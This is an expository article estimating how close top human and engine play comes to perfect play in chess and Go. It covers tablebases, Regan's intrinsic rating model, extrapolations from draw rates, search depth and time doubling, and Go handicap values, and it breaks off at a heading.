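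In the forum thread *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, a programmer who posts as syzygy describes software he has written that could in principle build the complete set of eight-piece endgame tables on ordinary hardware, but he doesn't expect anyone to finish before the end of 2030. Koistinen (2026), in the same thread, estimated that computing White's wins alone would take about three years with 150 large hard drives. The programmer replied that Koistinen had allowed far too little time for each table, although he had also counted too many tables.

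Even a complete set would apply only after 24 of the 32 pieces had left the board. By then most players have made most of their decisions, and many games have ended. Endgames also differ from the rest of chess. Having fewer pieces makes calculation easier, but a single careless king move can change the result. Memorized openings don't help, and players may be tired or short of time. An error rate from endgames could therefore be too high or too low for the game as a whole. The games that researchers have solved completely have a similar limitation, because they are mostly small.

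### Programs that seemed perfect

Solved games and endgames also show how far engines can be trusted to mark human moves elsewhere, because researchers can mark the engines too.

Two top awari programs, Marvin and Softwari, were thought to play almost perfectly until John Romein and Henri Bal solved the game and checked them. *Analysing KATAGO* (Husna and Müller, 2025) recounts that Marvin had chosen a correct move in only 82% of cases and Softwari in 87%. Before the game was solved, if a human had disagreed with either program, people would probably have assumed the human was wrong.

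Husna and Müller ran a similar test on the Go engine KataGo, using endgame puzzles in which safe stones divide the board into small, separate areas. An exact solver can solve each area and combine the results. KataGo played against the solver from winning positions. With a search of 500 positions per move, it kept the win in 90.8% of games from one set of positions and in every game from an easier set. On the 22 original puzzles, which usually have only one or two correct moves, it found a correct move about 74% of the time with a 100-position search.

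Searching longer improved the strong version of KataGo at first, but then made it worse on some puzzles. In one puzzle, it found a winning move after a short search but switched to a losing move after a longer one. In another, it spent nearly all its search on a losing move and never identified the only winning one, even after examining more than 200,000 positions. KataGo had particular trouble with long corridors of territory, where several moves are worth almost the same.

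These puzzles are deliberately awkward, and White wins them by only half a point, so KataGo would go wrong less often in an ordinary game. Husna and Müller also cite work by Haque and colleagues, who compared the chess engine Leela Chess Zero with tablebases and found five-piece endings far beyond its ability, even with a deep search. In Othello, by contrast, all 2,587 of the estimates Takizawa needed were correct, although such a proof has to include many one-sided positions, which are easier to judge.

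An engine therefore needs to be much more accurate than the player whose moves it is used to check. Suppose a player and an engine each find the only correct move in 90 of 100 positions, and their mistakes are unrelated. Only the player will be wrong in about 9 positions, only the engine in another 9, and both in 1. Counting every disagreement as a human error gives about 18 errors when the player made 10, and half of those 18 are engine errors. With an engine that is right in 99 of 100 positions, the count falls to about 11, close to the true 10. If the player has learned from the engine and shares its mistakes, those errors won't be counted.

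## Scoring human chess moves with an engine

Tablebases cover only the end of a chess game, so grading a whole game requires an engine's estimates. Grading individual moves provides a large sample, since a professional may play only 50 games a year but face about 1,500 serious decisions in them (Regan, *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, 2012). Regan's method uses the moves, not the results, to calculate an Intrinsic Performance Rating (IPR) on the Elo scale. He began this work because of a cheating accusation at the 2006 world championship, and *Doing Science Faithfully* (Regan, 2026) still lists the IPR among his model's main outputs.

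### Average error

The simplest score is the average error, or value lost per move. If the best move leaves a player 0.48 pawns ahead and the move they choose leaves them 0.27 behind, the error for that move is 0.75. Matej Guid and Ivan Bratko used a version of this measure, adjusted for the complexity of the positions, to compare the world chess champions in 2006.

Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, criticized that study because its engine, Crafty, searched only 12 plies and was no longer among the strongest. They also objected that the study looked only at Crafty's preferred move and the move the champion played. The other moves matter too, because finding the best move may show a lot of skill if every other move loses, but shows little if five moves are about equally good.

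Regan, Macieja and Haworth found in *Understanding Distributions of Chess Performances* that average error tracked the strength of tournaments well over large numbers of games. But they warned that it also varies with how tactically difficult a game is, so it doesn't measure skill by itself. Two cautious players who trade pieces early can have a very low average error because nearly every move available to them is harmless.

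### From moves to a rating

Regan's method first has an engine evaluate all the legal moves in a position, up to 50. Regan and Haworth used Rybka 3, a leading engine of the time, which needed six to eight hours of processor time per game. They left out the first eight moves of each game, repeated positions, and positions where one side was more than three pawns ahead.

The next step is to scale the losses, because people seem to make bigger errors when one side is ahead. In *When Data Serves Turkey* (2016), Regan reports that players rated 2600 lose about 0.06 pawns per move in even positions and 0.12 when they are three-quarters of a pawn ahead. The doubled loss probably doesn't mean that they play half as well when they are ahead. Regan attributes it to people judging differences in value relative to the size of the advantage. If the same side is ahead before and after the move, the scaled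 loss is the difference between ln(1 + advantage before) and ln(1 + advantage after). A half-pawn loss from a level position counts as ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The same loss by a player who is two pawns ahead counts as ln 3 − ln 2.5, or about 0.18.

The model then estimates how likely a player is to choose each move. If the best move has probability p0, a move with scaled loss δ has probability

p = p0^E, where E = exp((δ/s)^c)

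and the probabilities of all the moves add up to 1. A move that is as good as the best one has E = 1, so it is equally likely. Worse moves have larger exponents and smaller probabilities.

The letters s and c stand for sensitivity and consistency. A low s means the player notices small differences between moves, and a high c means the player rarely makes large mistakes. *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess* gives the former world champion Anatoly Karpov as an example of sensitivity, and Mikhail Tal, another former champion and a famous attacker, as an example of consistency in positions full of tactical dangers. Regan adjusts both numbers until the model's predictions match the moves the players chose in a set of games.

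The fit gave s = 0.078 and c = 0.502 for players rated about 2700, and s = 0.165 and c = 0.431 for players rated about 1600. With these values, the two groups differ far more in how often they make bad moves than in how often they make slightly inferior ones. In positions where a player has a 50% chance of finding the best move, the probability of choosing a move with a scaled loss of 0.05 is about 21% for the stronger group and 28% for the weaker one. For a move with a scaled loss of 0.5, the probabilities are about 0.015% and 3%.

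Averaging a player's errors over their own games would still favor players who had easy positions. Regan instead applies each player's fitted s and c to the same set of positions, taken from three world championship events held between 2005 and 2007. The model estimates the average error a player with those parameters would make in these positions, so all players are compared on equally difficult ones.

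The expected error on the fixed set was 0.0883 for players rated 2200 and 0.0572 for players rated 2700. A straight line fitted to these and four ratings in between gives

IPR = 3571 − 15413 × average error

Zero error gives a rating of 3571, and each hundredth of a scaled pawn of average error lowers the rating by about 154 points (15413 per scaled pawn). An average error of 0.0572 therefore gives 3571 − 882 = 2689. A rating of 2800 requires an average error of (3571 − 2800)/15413, or about 0.050.

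The method works well within the range of human ratings. According to *Magnus and the Turkey Grinder* (2016), the IPR for all the moves in world championship matches since 1971 was within two points of the players' average rating. Estimates from single events are much noisier. Magnus Carlsen's twelve regular games against Sergey Karjakin in the 2016 championship gave an IPR of 2835, plus or minus 135 points.

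### Zero error as perfect play

A player who always chooses the best move has an average error of zero, so 3571 can be read as the rating of perfect play. Regan concluded in 2012 that perfect play was rated under 3600, at least when measured with Rybka 3. He thought this reasonable because a top human could probably draw an occasional game against a perfect player, which would limit the difference between their ratings. On this reading, a 2800-rated player is further from perfect play (771 points) than from a 2200-rated master (600 points).

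The line also fitted closely when Regan added more data. For *When Data Serves Turkey*, he used nearly three million positions from players rated from about 1050 to 2800, and average error accounted for more than 99% of the variation in rating. In *Truth From Zero?* (2017), he argued that the games of weaker players alone were enough to determine where the line reached zero error.

The line fits human players well, but it may not stay straight at higher ratings. Rybka 3 itself does not fit the line. When its moves are scored by the same engine at the same settings, they show no errors, so the formula gives it a rating of 3571. Regan and Haworth put its strength at those settings at only 2650 to 2700, below the best humans. So a player could score zero error without being especially strong.

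Changing the engine, the scaling or the games also moves the supposed rating of perfect play:

| Measure | Rating at a perfect score |
|---|---|
| Scaled error, Rybka 3, 2012 | 3571 |
| Unscaled error, Komodo 10 and Stockfish 7, 2016 | at most 3200 |
| Scaled error, Komodo 10 and Stockfish 7, 2016 | about 3400 |
| Scaled error, games from July to December 2024 | 3193 |
| Agreement with the engine's first choice, 2025 | above 5000 |

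The two 2016 error estimates come from the same games, and both lines fit almost perfectly. Regan had good reasons for scaling the errors, but he noted in *When Data Serves Turkey* that he could have stopped at the unscaled fit and announced that perfection was 3200. One rating list put the versions of Komodo and Stockfish he used above that, at 3337 and 3354. By August 2025, an engine was rated above the scaled estimate too. Regan (2025), in *A Statistical Spectroscope for Fair Play and Growing Minds*, listed Stockfish 16 at 3544. Engine ratings come from a separate pool, so the comparison is rough, but a program shouldn't be rated a few hundred points above perfect play.

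A reader of the 2016 post suggested that the line only estimates the judging engine's own rating. Regan replied that it estimates the rating of perfect play as judged by that engine, and that stronger engines and deeper searches had generally lowered the estimate. If the reader were right, they should have raised it. A likelier explanation for the drop is that weaker engines record more false errors in everyone's play. If an engine would wrongly record an average error of 0.01 pawns per move for a perfect player, the 2012 line would reach zero error about 154 rating points too high. A better engine would reduce this bias, but it wouldn't show whether the relationship stays linear beyond the human range.

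The line can't settle this because the data don't extend to perfect play. In the University at Buffalo notes from 2025, Regan estimates that his judging engines play at a strength of about 3100 to 3200 with the search limits he sets. His data can distinguish skill levels up to about 3100, and above that he finds mostly noise. Replacing the straight line with a curve raised one 2025 estimate to about 3500. The method therefore gives good evidence that a 2800-rated player is at least 300 points short of perfect play, but it can't show how much larger the gap is.

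Even the ratings of humans depend somewhat on the engine. In *Magnus and the Turkey Grinder*, Regan found that the ratio between Komodo's scores and Stockfish's varied from 0.96 to 1.06 across groups of players with different ratings, though he had hoped for a fixed conversion. When he judged the 2016 championship's regular games with Komodo instead of Rybka, the combined IPR of Carlsen and Karjakin fell from 2865 to 2790.

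### Agreement with the engine's first choice

Regan also measures how often a player chooses the engine's first choice. In *Prof. Regan’s statistical system explained*, Regan (2025) expects a player rated 1400 to match Stockfish 16 on 39% of moves and a player rated 2800 to match it on 61%. The match rate therefore rises by about 1.6 percentage points per 100 rating points, and extending this trend in a straight line gives 100% at a rating of nearly 5300. That is about 2,500 points above the 2800-rated player, a gap more than three times the 2012 estimate.

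Even a perfect player wouldn't match any engine 100% of the time. *Four Data Science Curveballs* reports that two or more moves tie for best in 8–10% of positions, and which one the engine lists first is partly arbitrary. The line relating agreement to rating reaches 75%, the rate at which leading engines agree with each other, at about 3700. In the 2016 forum thread *Estimated Elo Perfect Play*, Regan got a figure above 4000 from slightly different percentages. Nobody knows how often a perfect player would agree with Stockfish, so neither number is the rating of perfect play. Regan's IPR formulas, which combined agreement with average error, gave perfect play a rating of 3475 at the time.

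Agreement with an engine may reveal little about players stronger than humans, such as AlphaZero. This Google DeepMind program learned chess by self-play and beat Stockfish in 2017 with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. In the comments on *Truth From Zero?*, Regan reported the results of checking ten of those wins with two engines. AlphaZero matched Komodo's first choice 59.5% of the time and Stockfish's 57.2%, about as often as humans rated above 2780 do. Its average error was about 0.02 pawns, although some of those errors may have been better moves than the engines' own. DeepMind had picked the ten games, so they may not be typical.

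### Decisive errors in a small average

Two players can have the same average error even if only one of them has made a mistake by the definition of perfect play. For example, two players might each make 40 moves in level positions. One loses 0.05 pawns on every move, and none of these losses changes the result. The other makes 39 moves with no error and one that loses two pawns and the game. Both have an average error of 0.05 pawns per move, but only the second player's error changed the result.

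Regan's scaling makes the second player look better. A two-pawn loss from a level position counts as ln 3, or about 1.10. Over 40 moves, that averages 0.027 per move, compared with 0.049 for the steady player. Regan and Haworth wanted the scaling to shrink large losses because a two-pawn blunder and a five-pawn blunder may be equally fatal. The consistency parameter does respond to large mistakes, but estimating it well takes many games.

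Errors are also concentrated in certain positions. Regan's 2025 talk covered players rated 2000 to 2200 at the 2024 World Senior Team Championship. Their IPR was 3235 on moves they made within 10 seconds and 1235 on moves that took them 10 to 15 minutes. They moved quickly when the right move was obvious and thought for a long time when they were in trouble, as Anderson and colleagues had found with endgame blunders. The model accounts for the values of the available moves but doesn't fully account for how easy the best one is to see.

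Ismail (2022), in *Human and Machine Intelligence in n-Person Games with Partial Knowledge*, measures errors in expected points instead of pawns. Ismail uses the results of engine games to convert an engine's score into an expected result, then adds up the losses over a game. A half-pawn error barely lowers the expected result in an easily won position, but may lower it a lot in a delicate one. By this measure, Carlsen lost 0.66 points a game in elite tournaments and championship matches, and 0.41 in championship matches alone.

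These figures still depend on which engine scores the moves. In matches between engines, the best version of Stockfish had a loss of −0.29 points a game, which would mean it played better than perfectly. The loss was negative because weaker engines scored its moves. This affects human losses less, because the engines are much stronger than the human players.

### Moves that trouble a human

A player can do well by choosing a slightly inferior move that the opponent is likely to answer badly, but an average-error measure counts that choice as a mistake. Ismail therefore calculates a second score that rewards good results as well as accuracy. Bobby Fischer and Carlsen tie on this score in elite games, even though Fischer lost more expected points per game (0.75, compared with Carlsen's 0.66). Ismail suggests Fischer's moves provoked more errors from his opponents. But the grandmasters' scores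 aren't adjusted for the strength of their opponents, so Fischer may have faced weaker ones.

Regan has wanted for years to measure how much challenge a player creates for the opponent. *Depth of Satisficing* (2015) describes work with his student Tamal Biswas on how difficult a decision is and how deeply players think before they settle on a move. In *Estimated Elo Perfect Play*, Regan said he would use that work to measure challenge. In August 2025, he still thought the IPR might give too much weight to accuracy and too little to challenge.

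Newer models predict human moves directly. *Well-Calibrated Result Probabilities and Human Move Prediction for Elite Classical Chess* (2026) describes two models trained on about 266,000 games between players rated 2400 or higher. One estimates the chances of a win, draw and loss from a position, and the other ranks the legal moves by how likely a strong human is to play them. A researcher could combine such models to find moves that would not change the result if both sides played correctly but are likely to lead a human opponent into a mistake.

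## Estimating the rating of a perfect chess player

In 2012, Regan used the average error in players' moves to estimate that a perfect player would be rated 3571, but the estimate changed each time he used a different engine or set of games. Estimates based on game results vary even more, from about 3400 to over 25,000. Nearly all of them assume that chess is a draw with perfect play. They also give the perfect player a single rating, although many different players could be perfect and some would score much better than others against imperfect opponents.

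### Upper limits from luck

A player who picks chess moves at random has a tiny chance of drawing against a perfect player. The Elo formula turns any score above zero into a finite rating difference, so this chance puts an upper limit on the perfect player's rating.

Shannon's figures for chess are about 35 legal moves per position and 40 moves per player in a game. If chess is a draw, then a random mover who hasn't yet made a mistake always has at least one move that keeps the draw. In the worst case there is exactly one, and the chance of finding it 40 times in a row is (1/35)^40. A draw is worth half a point, so

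expected score = 0.5 × (1/35)^40 ≈ 8.6 × 10^-63

D = 400 × log10(1/expected score) ≈ 24,800

A tournament of deliberately strange chess programs gave a random mover a rating of 477, which puts the limit at about 25,300.

The limit is lower if we assume a stronger player, one who sees three sensible moves in every position, only one of which keeps the draw, and picks among them at random. Over 40 moves, this player's expected score is 0.5 × (1/3)^40, or about 4 × 10^-20, which corresponds to a rating difference of about 7,750. Magnus Carlsen, whose peak rating of 2882 is the highest in history, is surely stronger than this player, so perfect play can't be rated above about 10,640.

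Both limits are loose because they rest on the assumption that only one move keeps the draw at each turn. In most positions several moves probably do, and a good player finds one of them far more than a third of the time. The next table uses the same 40-move game and 2882 rating but varies the player's chance of keeping the draw on each move.

| Chance of keeping the draw, per move | Expected score | Upper limit for perfect play |
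|---|---|---|
| 33% | 4 × 10^-20 | 10,640 |
| 80% | 0.00007 | 4,550 |
| 90% | 0.007 | 3,730 |
| 95% | 0.064 | 3,350 |

The estimate depends almost entirely on which row is right for Carlsen, and nobody knows that. It also depends on the length of the game. Games between computers on one server averaged 64 moves, and assuming that length would raise the first two limits to about 40,100 and 15,200. A perfect player who wanted to win would have good reason to prolong the game, since every extra move gives the opponent another chance to make a mistake.

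### Upper limits from match scores

Setting a tighter limit on a perfect player's rating requires an opponent who would score against that player often enough to measure. If a 2800-rated grandmaster drew one game in fifty against a perfect player and lost the rest, the grandmaster would average 0.01 points per game, which would put the perfect player's rating at about 3600.

| Games a 2800-rated player draws | Rating of the perfect player |
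|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 3,440 |
| 1 in 50 | 3,600 |
| 1 in 200 | 3,840 |
| 1 in 500 | 4,000 |

These frequencies are guesses, because grandmasters can't play a perfect opponent and hardly ever play long, serious matches against the best engines. Stockfish's developers say that rating their engine on the human scale is almost impossible, because a human would have to keep playing it until they had at least a handful of draws and wins. If the human drew one game in fifty, five draws would take about 250 games. Even then, chance could easily produce three draws or seven, so the estimated rating difference could be anywhere from about 740 to 890 points.

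Regan avoids this problem by using an engine as the weaker player. In the University at Buffalo notes, he applies his top-class standard to a slightly randomized Stockfish 17 with two hours per game and 30 extra seconds per move. The standard requires a score of at least 25% against every possible opponent, so a perfect player could be rated at most about 190 points above Stockfish. He rounds this to 200, which puts the limit in the 3800s, and treats 3500 to 4000 as the reasonable range for perfect play.

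The 25% is a judgement too, not an experimental result. In *Estimated Elo Perfect Play*, Regan gave the 2016 versions of Stockfish and Komodo an expected score of only 10% against any opponent. By the Elo formula, a perfect player would then be at most 382 points stronger (Regan's own figure was 366). Engines have improved since then, so 25% is reasonable.

Still, this argument is less sensitive to a bad guess than most. If the true figure were 5%, the limit would be only about 510 points above Stockfish. The 25% figure also has some indirect support. An opponent would have to win more than half of all games to hold Stockfish below that score, and today's other top engines hardly ever beat it from a balanced opening.

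A limit relative to Stockfish also requires a rating for Stockfish. In the forum thread *Real engine ELO* (2026), a poster noted that Stockfish 17.1 had almost 3800 points on the blitz list kept by CCRL, a group that tests engines, but 3600 on its list for slower games, and thought that at least one list must be wrong. John Kominek replied that the lists are separate rating pools, and that fast games bring out differences between engines more strongly. Regan's 25% therefore gives a limit of almost 4000 on the blitz list and about 3800 on the slower list, which is closer to the conditions Regan had in mind.

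### Draw rates

Stronger players draw more often. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) notes that 75% of the games in the first world championship match, in 1886, had a winner, compared with less than 25% of the slow games in Carlsen's five championship matches. If chess is a draw, two perfect players would draw every time. One could therefore try to estimate a perfect player's rating by plotting draw rates against ratings and seeing where the curve reaches 100%.

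In the Lichess forum thread *is there a maximum theoretical elo*, one poster fitted a straight line to the draw rates of humans and engines. The line reaches 100% draws at a rating of about 5,237. The poster considered this a minimum, because the curve would probably flatten at ratings that engines hadn't yet reached. In the comments on Friedel's *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* (2026), a reader called jbuczyna recalls getting a much lower figure, about 3,800, around 2010 from how draws between computers increased with ratings and thinking time. The reader now thinks 3,700 might be closer.

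A made-up example shows how two estimates can be so far apart. Suppose players rated 2800 draw 60% of their games with each other and players rated 3400 draw 80%. A straight line through these points reaches 100% at 4000. But the points also fit a curve on which the share of games with a winner halves every 600 rating points. On that curve, 10% of games still have a winner at 4000 and 1% do at about 6000, and the share never reaches zero. Only games between players rated far above 3400 could show which estimate is right.

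A more basic objection is that players can draw every game without being perfect. H. G. Muller, a chess programmer, pointed out in the thread *Perfect play* that a 100% draw rate means only that the difference between two players' imperfections is too small to decide a game. The Chess.com thread *the rating of a perfect player* notes that human players rated about 2700 often draw with each other, yet top engines score close to 100% against them.

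Stockfish 14 drew 74 of its 100 games against Leela Chess Zero in the final of the 2021 Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC). In a test reported in *Useful data*, a collection of the Stockfish project's test results, Stockfish 17 played Stockfish 14 from 35,840 balanced openings, twice from each with colors reversed, at one minute per game plus a small increment. Stockfish 17 scored more points in 13,475 of these pairs of games and fewer in only 131. Stockfish 14 was therefore still making mistakes that a later version could exploit, even though it was already far stronger than any human.

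Draw rates also depend on where the games start. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reports that Stockfish drew 81 of 100 games in the TCEC final of 2019 but only 36 in the final that ended in April 2026. The organizers impose openings that favor one side, and more lopsided openings are probably the main reason for the fall. A plot of these results that ignored the openings would make engines appear to be moving away from perfect play, though they didn't get worse.

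### Search depth

Another approach is to measure how much an engine gains by looking one ply further ahead, then extend the trend to the end of the game. Ferreira (2013) had the engine Houdini 1.5a play 24,000 games against itself at depths from 6 to 20 plies. He compared its play with that of grandmasters and estimated the 20-ply version's rating at 2894. Each extra ply added about 66.3 points.

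If an average game lasts 80 plies, an engine that searched all 80 would have a rating of

2894 + 60 × 66.3 = 6,872

For a 64-move game, which has 128 plies, the same line gives a rating of about 10,050. The estimate rises by more than 3,000 points only because the games are longer.

It also assumes that the 60th extra ply adds as many rating points as the first. If each extra ply added 5% fewer points than the one before, the rating would be about 4,160 at 80 plies and 4,220 at 128. A decline that small would be hard to notice over part of Ferreira's range, but it would remove more than half of the supposed gap between humans and perfect play.

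An engine also skips most of the possible lines within its nominal depth. At a depth of 50, Stockfish 15.1 considers an average of only about 1.5 moves per ply, according to the Stockfish project. It discards most moves early and looks much further along a few lines, so it sometimes misses a short checkmate that a simpler search would find. The meaning of depth also changes between versions. Stockfish 10 has to examine about 338 times as many positions as Stockfish 17 to reach depth 49. An engine that reported a depth of 80 would not have examined every possible line over the next 80 plies, so even if the straight line held to that depth, it wouldn't end at perfect play.

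### More thinking time

Thinking time is easier to define than depth. Regan wrote *The New Chess World Champion*, a University at Buffalo page, when the engine Komodo 8 was rated close to 3300. It reported that people had once expected each doubling of speed to add 50 rating points, but by then expected about 30. If the gains keep shrinking, their total may approach a limit. The page separately estimated the rating of perfect play at 3400 by treating chess as a game with 14 levels of skill. Stockfish is now rated above 3400 on both CCRL lists.

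The most detailed experiment appears in the forum thread *Doubling of time control*. Komodo 9.3 played against itself on one processor core, starting from ten seconds per game plus a tenth of a second per move. Eight successive doublings of its time added 144, 133, 112, 101, 93, 73, 59 and 51 points, for a total of 766. The gains clearly shrink, but where they end depends on how one continues the series:

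| Assumption about later doublings | Total gain at the limit |
|---|---|
| Each gain is about 13 points smaller than the last | 839 |
| The gains follow an S-shaped curve fitted by a poster called Ajedrecista | 863 |
| Each gain is about 14% smaller than the last | 1,085 |

Ajedrecista first tried a version of the curve that has no limit because it lets the slower engine's score fall to zero. This version was 195 points too high by the eighth doubling, so he made the curve level off earlier.

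Kai Laskos, who had run similar tests, estimated two different rating ceilings from the Komodo results. He extrapolated the results to 4400–4800 on the CCRL scale in *Estimated Elo Perfect Play*, but in *Doubling of time control* he estimated that further doublings of the time control would stop helping at 3700–3800.

Even a correct curve would describe only Komodo 9.3. More time lets an engine search further but doesn't fix how it evaluates positions. A poster in *Perfect play* warned that a new kind of engine, perhaps one using neural networks, would make curves based on the old kind irrelevant. Stockfish adopted a neural network in version 12. In the very fast test games in *Useful data*, that version was 174 to 217 points stronger, depending on the openings, than version 11 with the same thinking time.

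The tests of Stockfish 17 against Stockfish 14 show that the shrinking gains are partly a product of the openings. Stockfish 17 always had a minute per game plus 0.6 seconds per move, while the older version had the same time, four times as much or eight times as much. Extra time for Stockfish 14 reduced its deficit as follows:

| Openings and scale | Points per doubling, up to 4× time | Points for the doubling from 4× to 8× |
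|---|---|---|
| Balanced, Elo | 26 | 12 |
| Unbalanced, Elo | 38 | 42 |
| Balanced, pairs of games | 52 | 53 |
| Unbalanced, pairs of games | 61 | 48 |

The value of a doubling fell by half in games from balanced openings but didn't fall at all in games from unbalanced ones. Extending the trend from balanced openings would suggest that the limit was close. The last two rows use a scale that compares how many pairs of games each engine won, counting a 2–0 result double and ignoring pairs that ended level. The choice of openings matters much less on this scale, and there is no sign of diminishing returns with balanced openings.

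This happens because draws pull Elo ratings together. In the thread *Elo points gain from doubling time*, Muller imagined an engine that wins 9.9% of its games, loses 0.1% and draws the rest. It scores 54.9%, a lead of 34 Elo points over its opponent. Without the draws, it wins 99 games for every one it loses, a lead of about 800 points. Both numbers are correct, but the first predicts the score of the match, and the second predicts which engine will win a game that isn't drawn. Ed Schröder rated a list of engines without draws in *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?*, and Stockfish 13 came out at 4098.

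Small experiments are also noisy. In *time odds matches*, Komodo Dragon 2.5 gained 55, 47, 44 and 34 points as its thinking time doubled four times, from one second to sixteen. Stockfish 14 gained 37, 35, 15 and 27 points from the same doublings. A curve fitted to its first three gains would have predicted almost no gain from the fourth doubling.

Laskos eventually stopped naming a limiting rating for the perfect engine, partly because different perfect players could have very different ratings. In November 2020, a poster in *Doubling of time control* noted that Stockfish 12 already had about 3700 points on the CCRL blitz list and had lost only 13 of 1,390 games. Three years earlier, another poster had wondered whether searching deeply enough to reach that level might take 30 years. Laskos replied that an engine's gains depend on the openings, the opponents and how the rating formula treats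 draws.

### How close chess is to a draw

These estimates assume that chess is a draw with perfect play, which looks very safe. The best evidence from slow games comes from correspondence chess, where players may use engines freely and can spend days or weeks on a move. The 34th world correspondence championship final began in December 2024, and by 23 August 2026, 54% of its games had finished, all as draws (Tani, 2026, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). Some of the remaining games could still produce a winner, since players have more reason to continue when one side has winning chances.

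Earlier finals had a few decisive games, though not all of them are useful evidence about chess. CCLA, an American correspondence chess league, lists draw rates of about 90% to 93% for the 29th and 30th championships and 87.5% for the 32nd. The lower figure is largely due to one competitor who lost 13 of 16 games. According to The Spectator, that player seems to have forfeited nearly all of those 13, often in satisfactory positions. The champion, Jon Edwards, won two games, one against that player and one after what looks like a slip in entering a move. Leaving aside such cases, the 120 games that didn't involve that player produced one ordinary win. Edwards spent thousands of hours trying to win another of his games and failed.

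Engines show the same pattern at faster speeds. The Stockfish project reports that top engines draw nearly 100% of games against opponents of similar strength from the normal starting position or any balanced opening, especially with more time or better hardware. Competitions have to prevent so many draws. *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025) notes that the two TCEC finalists had almost no freedom to choose their opening moves and played each opening in pairs of games. Even with those openings, 47% of the games were draws.

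None of this proves that Stockfish is close to perfect, for the reason Muller gave. Correspondence players mostly consult the same few engines, so two opponents may overlook the same winning idea. But if the starting position is a draw and Stockfish is already hard to get into a losing position, even a perfect opponent that sets traps may win only a modest share of slow games.

Friedel, a co-founder of ChessBase, used this reasoning in August 2026 to argue that no player or program would ever exceed a rating of about 4000. He wrote that a program that calculates deeply enough can always steer the game to a draw, so an opponent of similar strength can't win. The argument supports some ceiling, but not the specific figure of 4000, which is Friedel's own estimate. His article includes a curve that levels off at 4000, but ChatGPT drew it because he asked for a curve with that shape.

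The figure also means little unless it refers to a particular rating list. According to the Stockfish project, Stockfish 15.1, released in December 2022, had already passed 4000 on some lists. A player that can't beat its equals can still gain rating points by beating weaker opponents more reliably than anyone else.

### The estimates compared

The gaps below use 2850 as a round figure for the best human, a little under Carlsen's peak.

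| Method | Rating of perfect play | Gap from the best human |
|---|---|---|
| Random mover finds every drawing move | at most 25,300 | at most 22,450 |
| Random choice among three sensible moves | at most 10,640 | at most 7,790 |
| Search depth, 128 plies | 10,050 | 7,200 |
| Search depth, 80 plies | 6,872 | 4,020 |
| Draw rates, straight line | 5,237 | 2,390 |
| Komodo's gains from more time, Laskos's two readings | 3,700–4,800 | 850–1,950 |
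| Friedel's ceiling | 4,000 | 1,150 |
| Stockfish scores 25% against anyone | at most 3,800–4,000 | at most 950–1,150 |
| Draw rates, jbuczyna | 3,700–3,800 | 850–950 |
| A 2800-rated player draws one game in 50 | 3,600 | 750 |
| Zero average error, Rybka 3 | 3,571 | 720 |
| Fourteen levels of skill | 3,400 | 550 |

The limits from luck are valid under their assumptions but too loose to be useful. The depth estimates deserve almost no weight, because a small change in the curve or the length of the game moves them by thousands of points. Draw rates and time-doubling tests provide real information about engines, but the ceilings estimated from them depend on the openings and on a choice of curve that the data can't determine. The agreement among several of the low estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, since people tend to prefer a curve that ends a little above the best engine of the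 day.

Regan's argument deserves the most weight because it doesn't extend a trend, and an error in its percentage would have a limited effect on the estimate. The strongest engines provide a rough lower limit, since a perfect player that also set its opponents difficult problems should do at least as well as they do. Together, the argument and this limit put perfect play at about 3600 to 4000, or roughly 750 to 1,150 points above the best human. The error could be larger than this range suggests, because so few games connect the human and engine ratings.

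If the gap is 750 points, the best human would draw about one game in 38 against a perfect player and lose the rest. If it is 1,150 points, the best human would draw about one in 375. The gap could be even larger if a future engine scored well over 75% against Stockfish 17 in slow games from balanced openings, with Stockfish varying its play, because Regan's 25% figure would then be wrong.

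## Handicap matches in Go and chess

Games without a handicap between humans and the best programs are too one-sided to show the size of the gap. In a handicap match, the stronger side gives the weaker side a head start, and the players adjust it until each wins about half the games. The final head start measures the gap between them. Close scores are the most informative, although it takes many games to tell a true win rate of 50% from one of 30%.

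### Komi and the value of a stone

In Go, White receives points, called komi, for moving second. Under Japanese rules komi is 6.5 points, and the half point prevents ties. In a handicap game, Black places two or more stones before White's first move, and White gets little or no komi.

antti (2020), in *Table*, works out what this is worth. Suppose a komi of 6.5 points makes the game even. If Black passes on the first turn, White now moves first, and Black would need 6.5 points of komi to make the game even again. Going from 6.5 points for White to 6.5 points for Black is a swing of 13 points, so one move at the start is worth about 13 points, twice the komi.

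A "one-stone" handicap only removes White's komi, so it is worth half a move, or 6.5 points. A two-stone handicap is the same as removing komi and having White pass once, so it is worth one and a half moves, or 19.5 points.

Handicap stones therefore don't add up exactly. Suppose A and B are even when A gives B one stone, and B and C are even when B gives C one stone. The gap between A and C is then 6.5 + 6.5 = 13 points. But if A gives C two stones, C receives 19.5 points, which is 6.5 more than the gap. The value of an extra stone also depends on where it goes. The fourth stone is worth more than the fifth because it takes the last empty corner.

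antti also used KataGo to value the handicaps in two ways. One was to read off its estimate of Black's lead when White has no komi. The other was to raise White's komi until KataGo rated the game as even.

| Handicap stones | Moves ahead | KataGo's estimate of the lead | Komi that makes the game even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 17.9 | 21.5 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 30.8 | 35 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 46.2 | 51.5 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 59.4 | 64 |
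| 6 | 5.5 | 72.4 | 79.5 |
| 9 | 8.5 | 110.7 | 122.5 |

The columns differ because KataGo's estimates of large leads aren't reliable. In Vargo's thread *KataGo : How many stones ?*, Bill Spight gives a figure that doesn't depend on an engine. In 1976 he calculated from handicap games between professionals that a stone was worth about 13.75 points and the first stone half that, which makes two stones worth about 20.6 points. Most reports of recent matches use 18 or 18.5.

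A stone is worth many Elo points between very strong players. In the forum thread *Strength as error distribution*, a poster called gennan noted that KataGo gave Black a 44% chance of winning on an empty board, and 6.2% if Black passed. By the Elo formula, that one move is worth about 430 points. Two handicap stones would offset about 645 points, and a player that far behind would win about one even game in 42. So a program can win practically every even game against a champion while being only a few stones stronger. Among weaker players a stone is worth fewer points, because their larger mistakes often outweigh it.

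### Three or four stones against God

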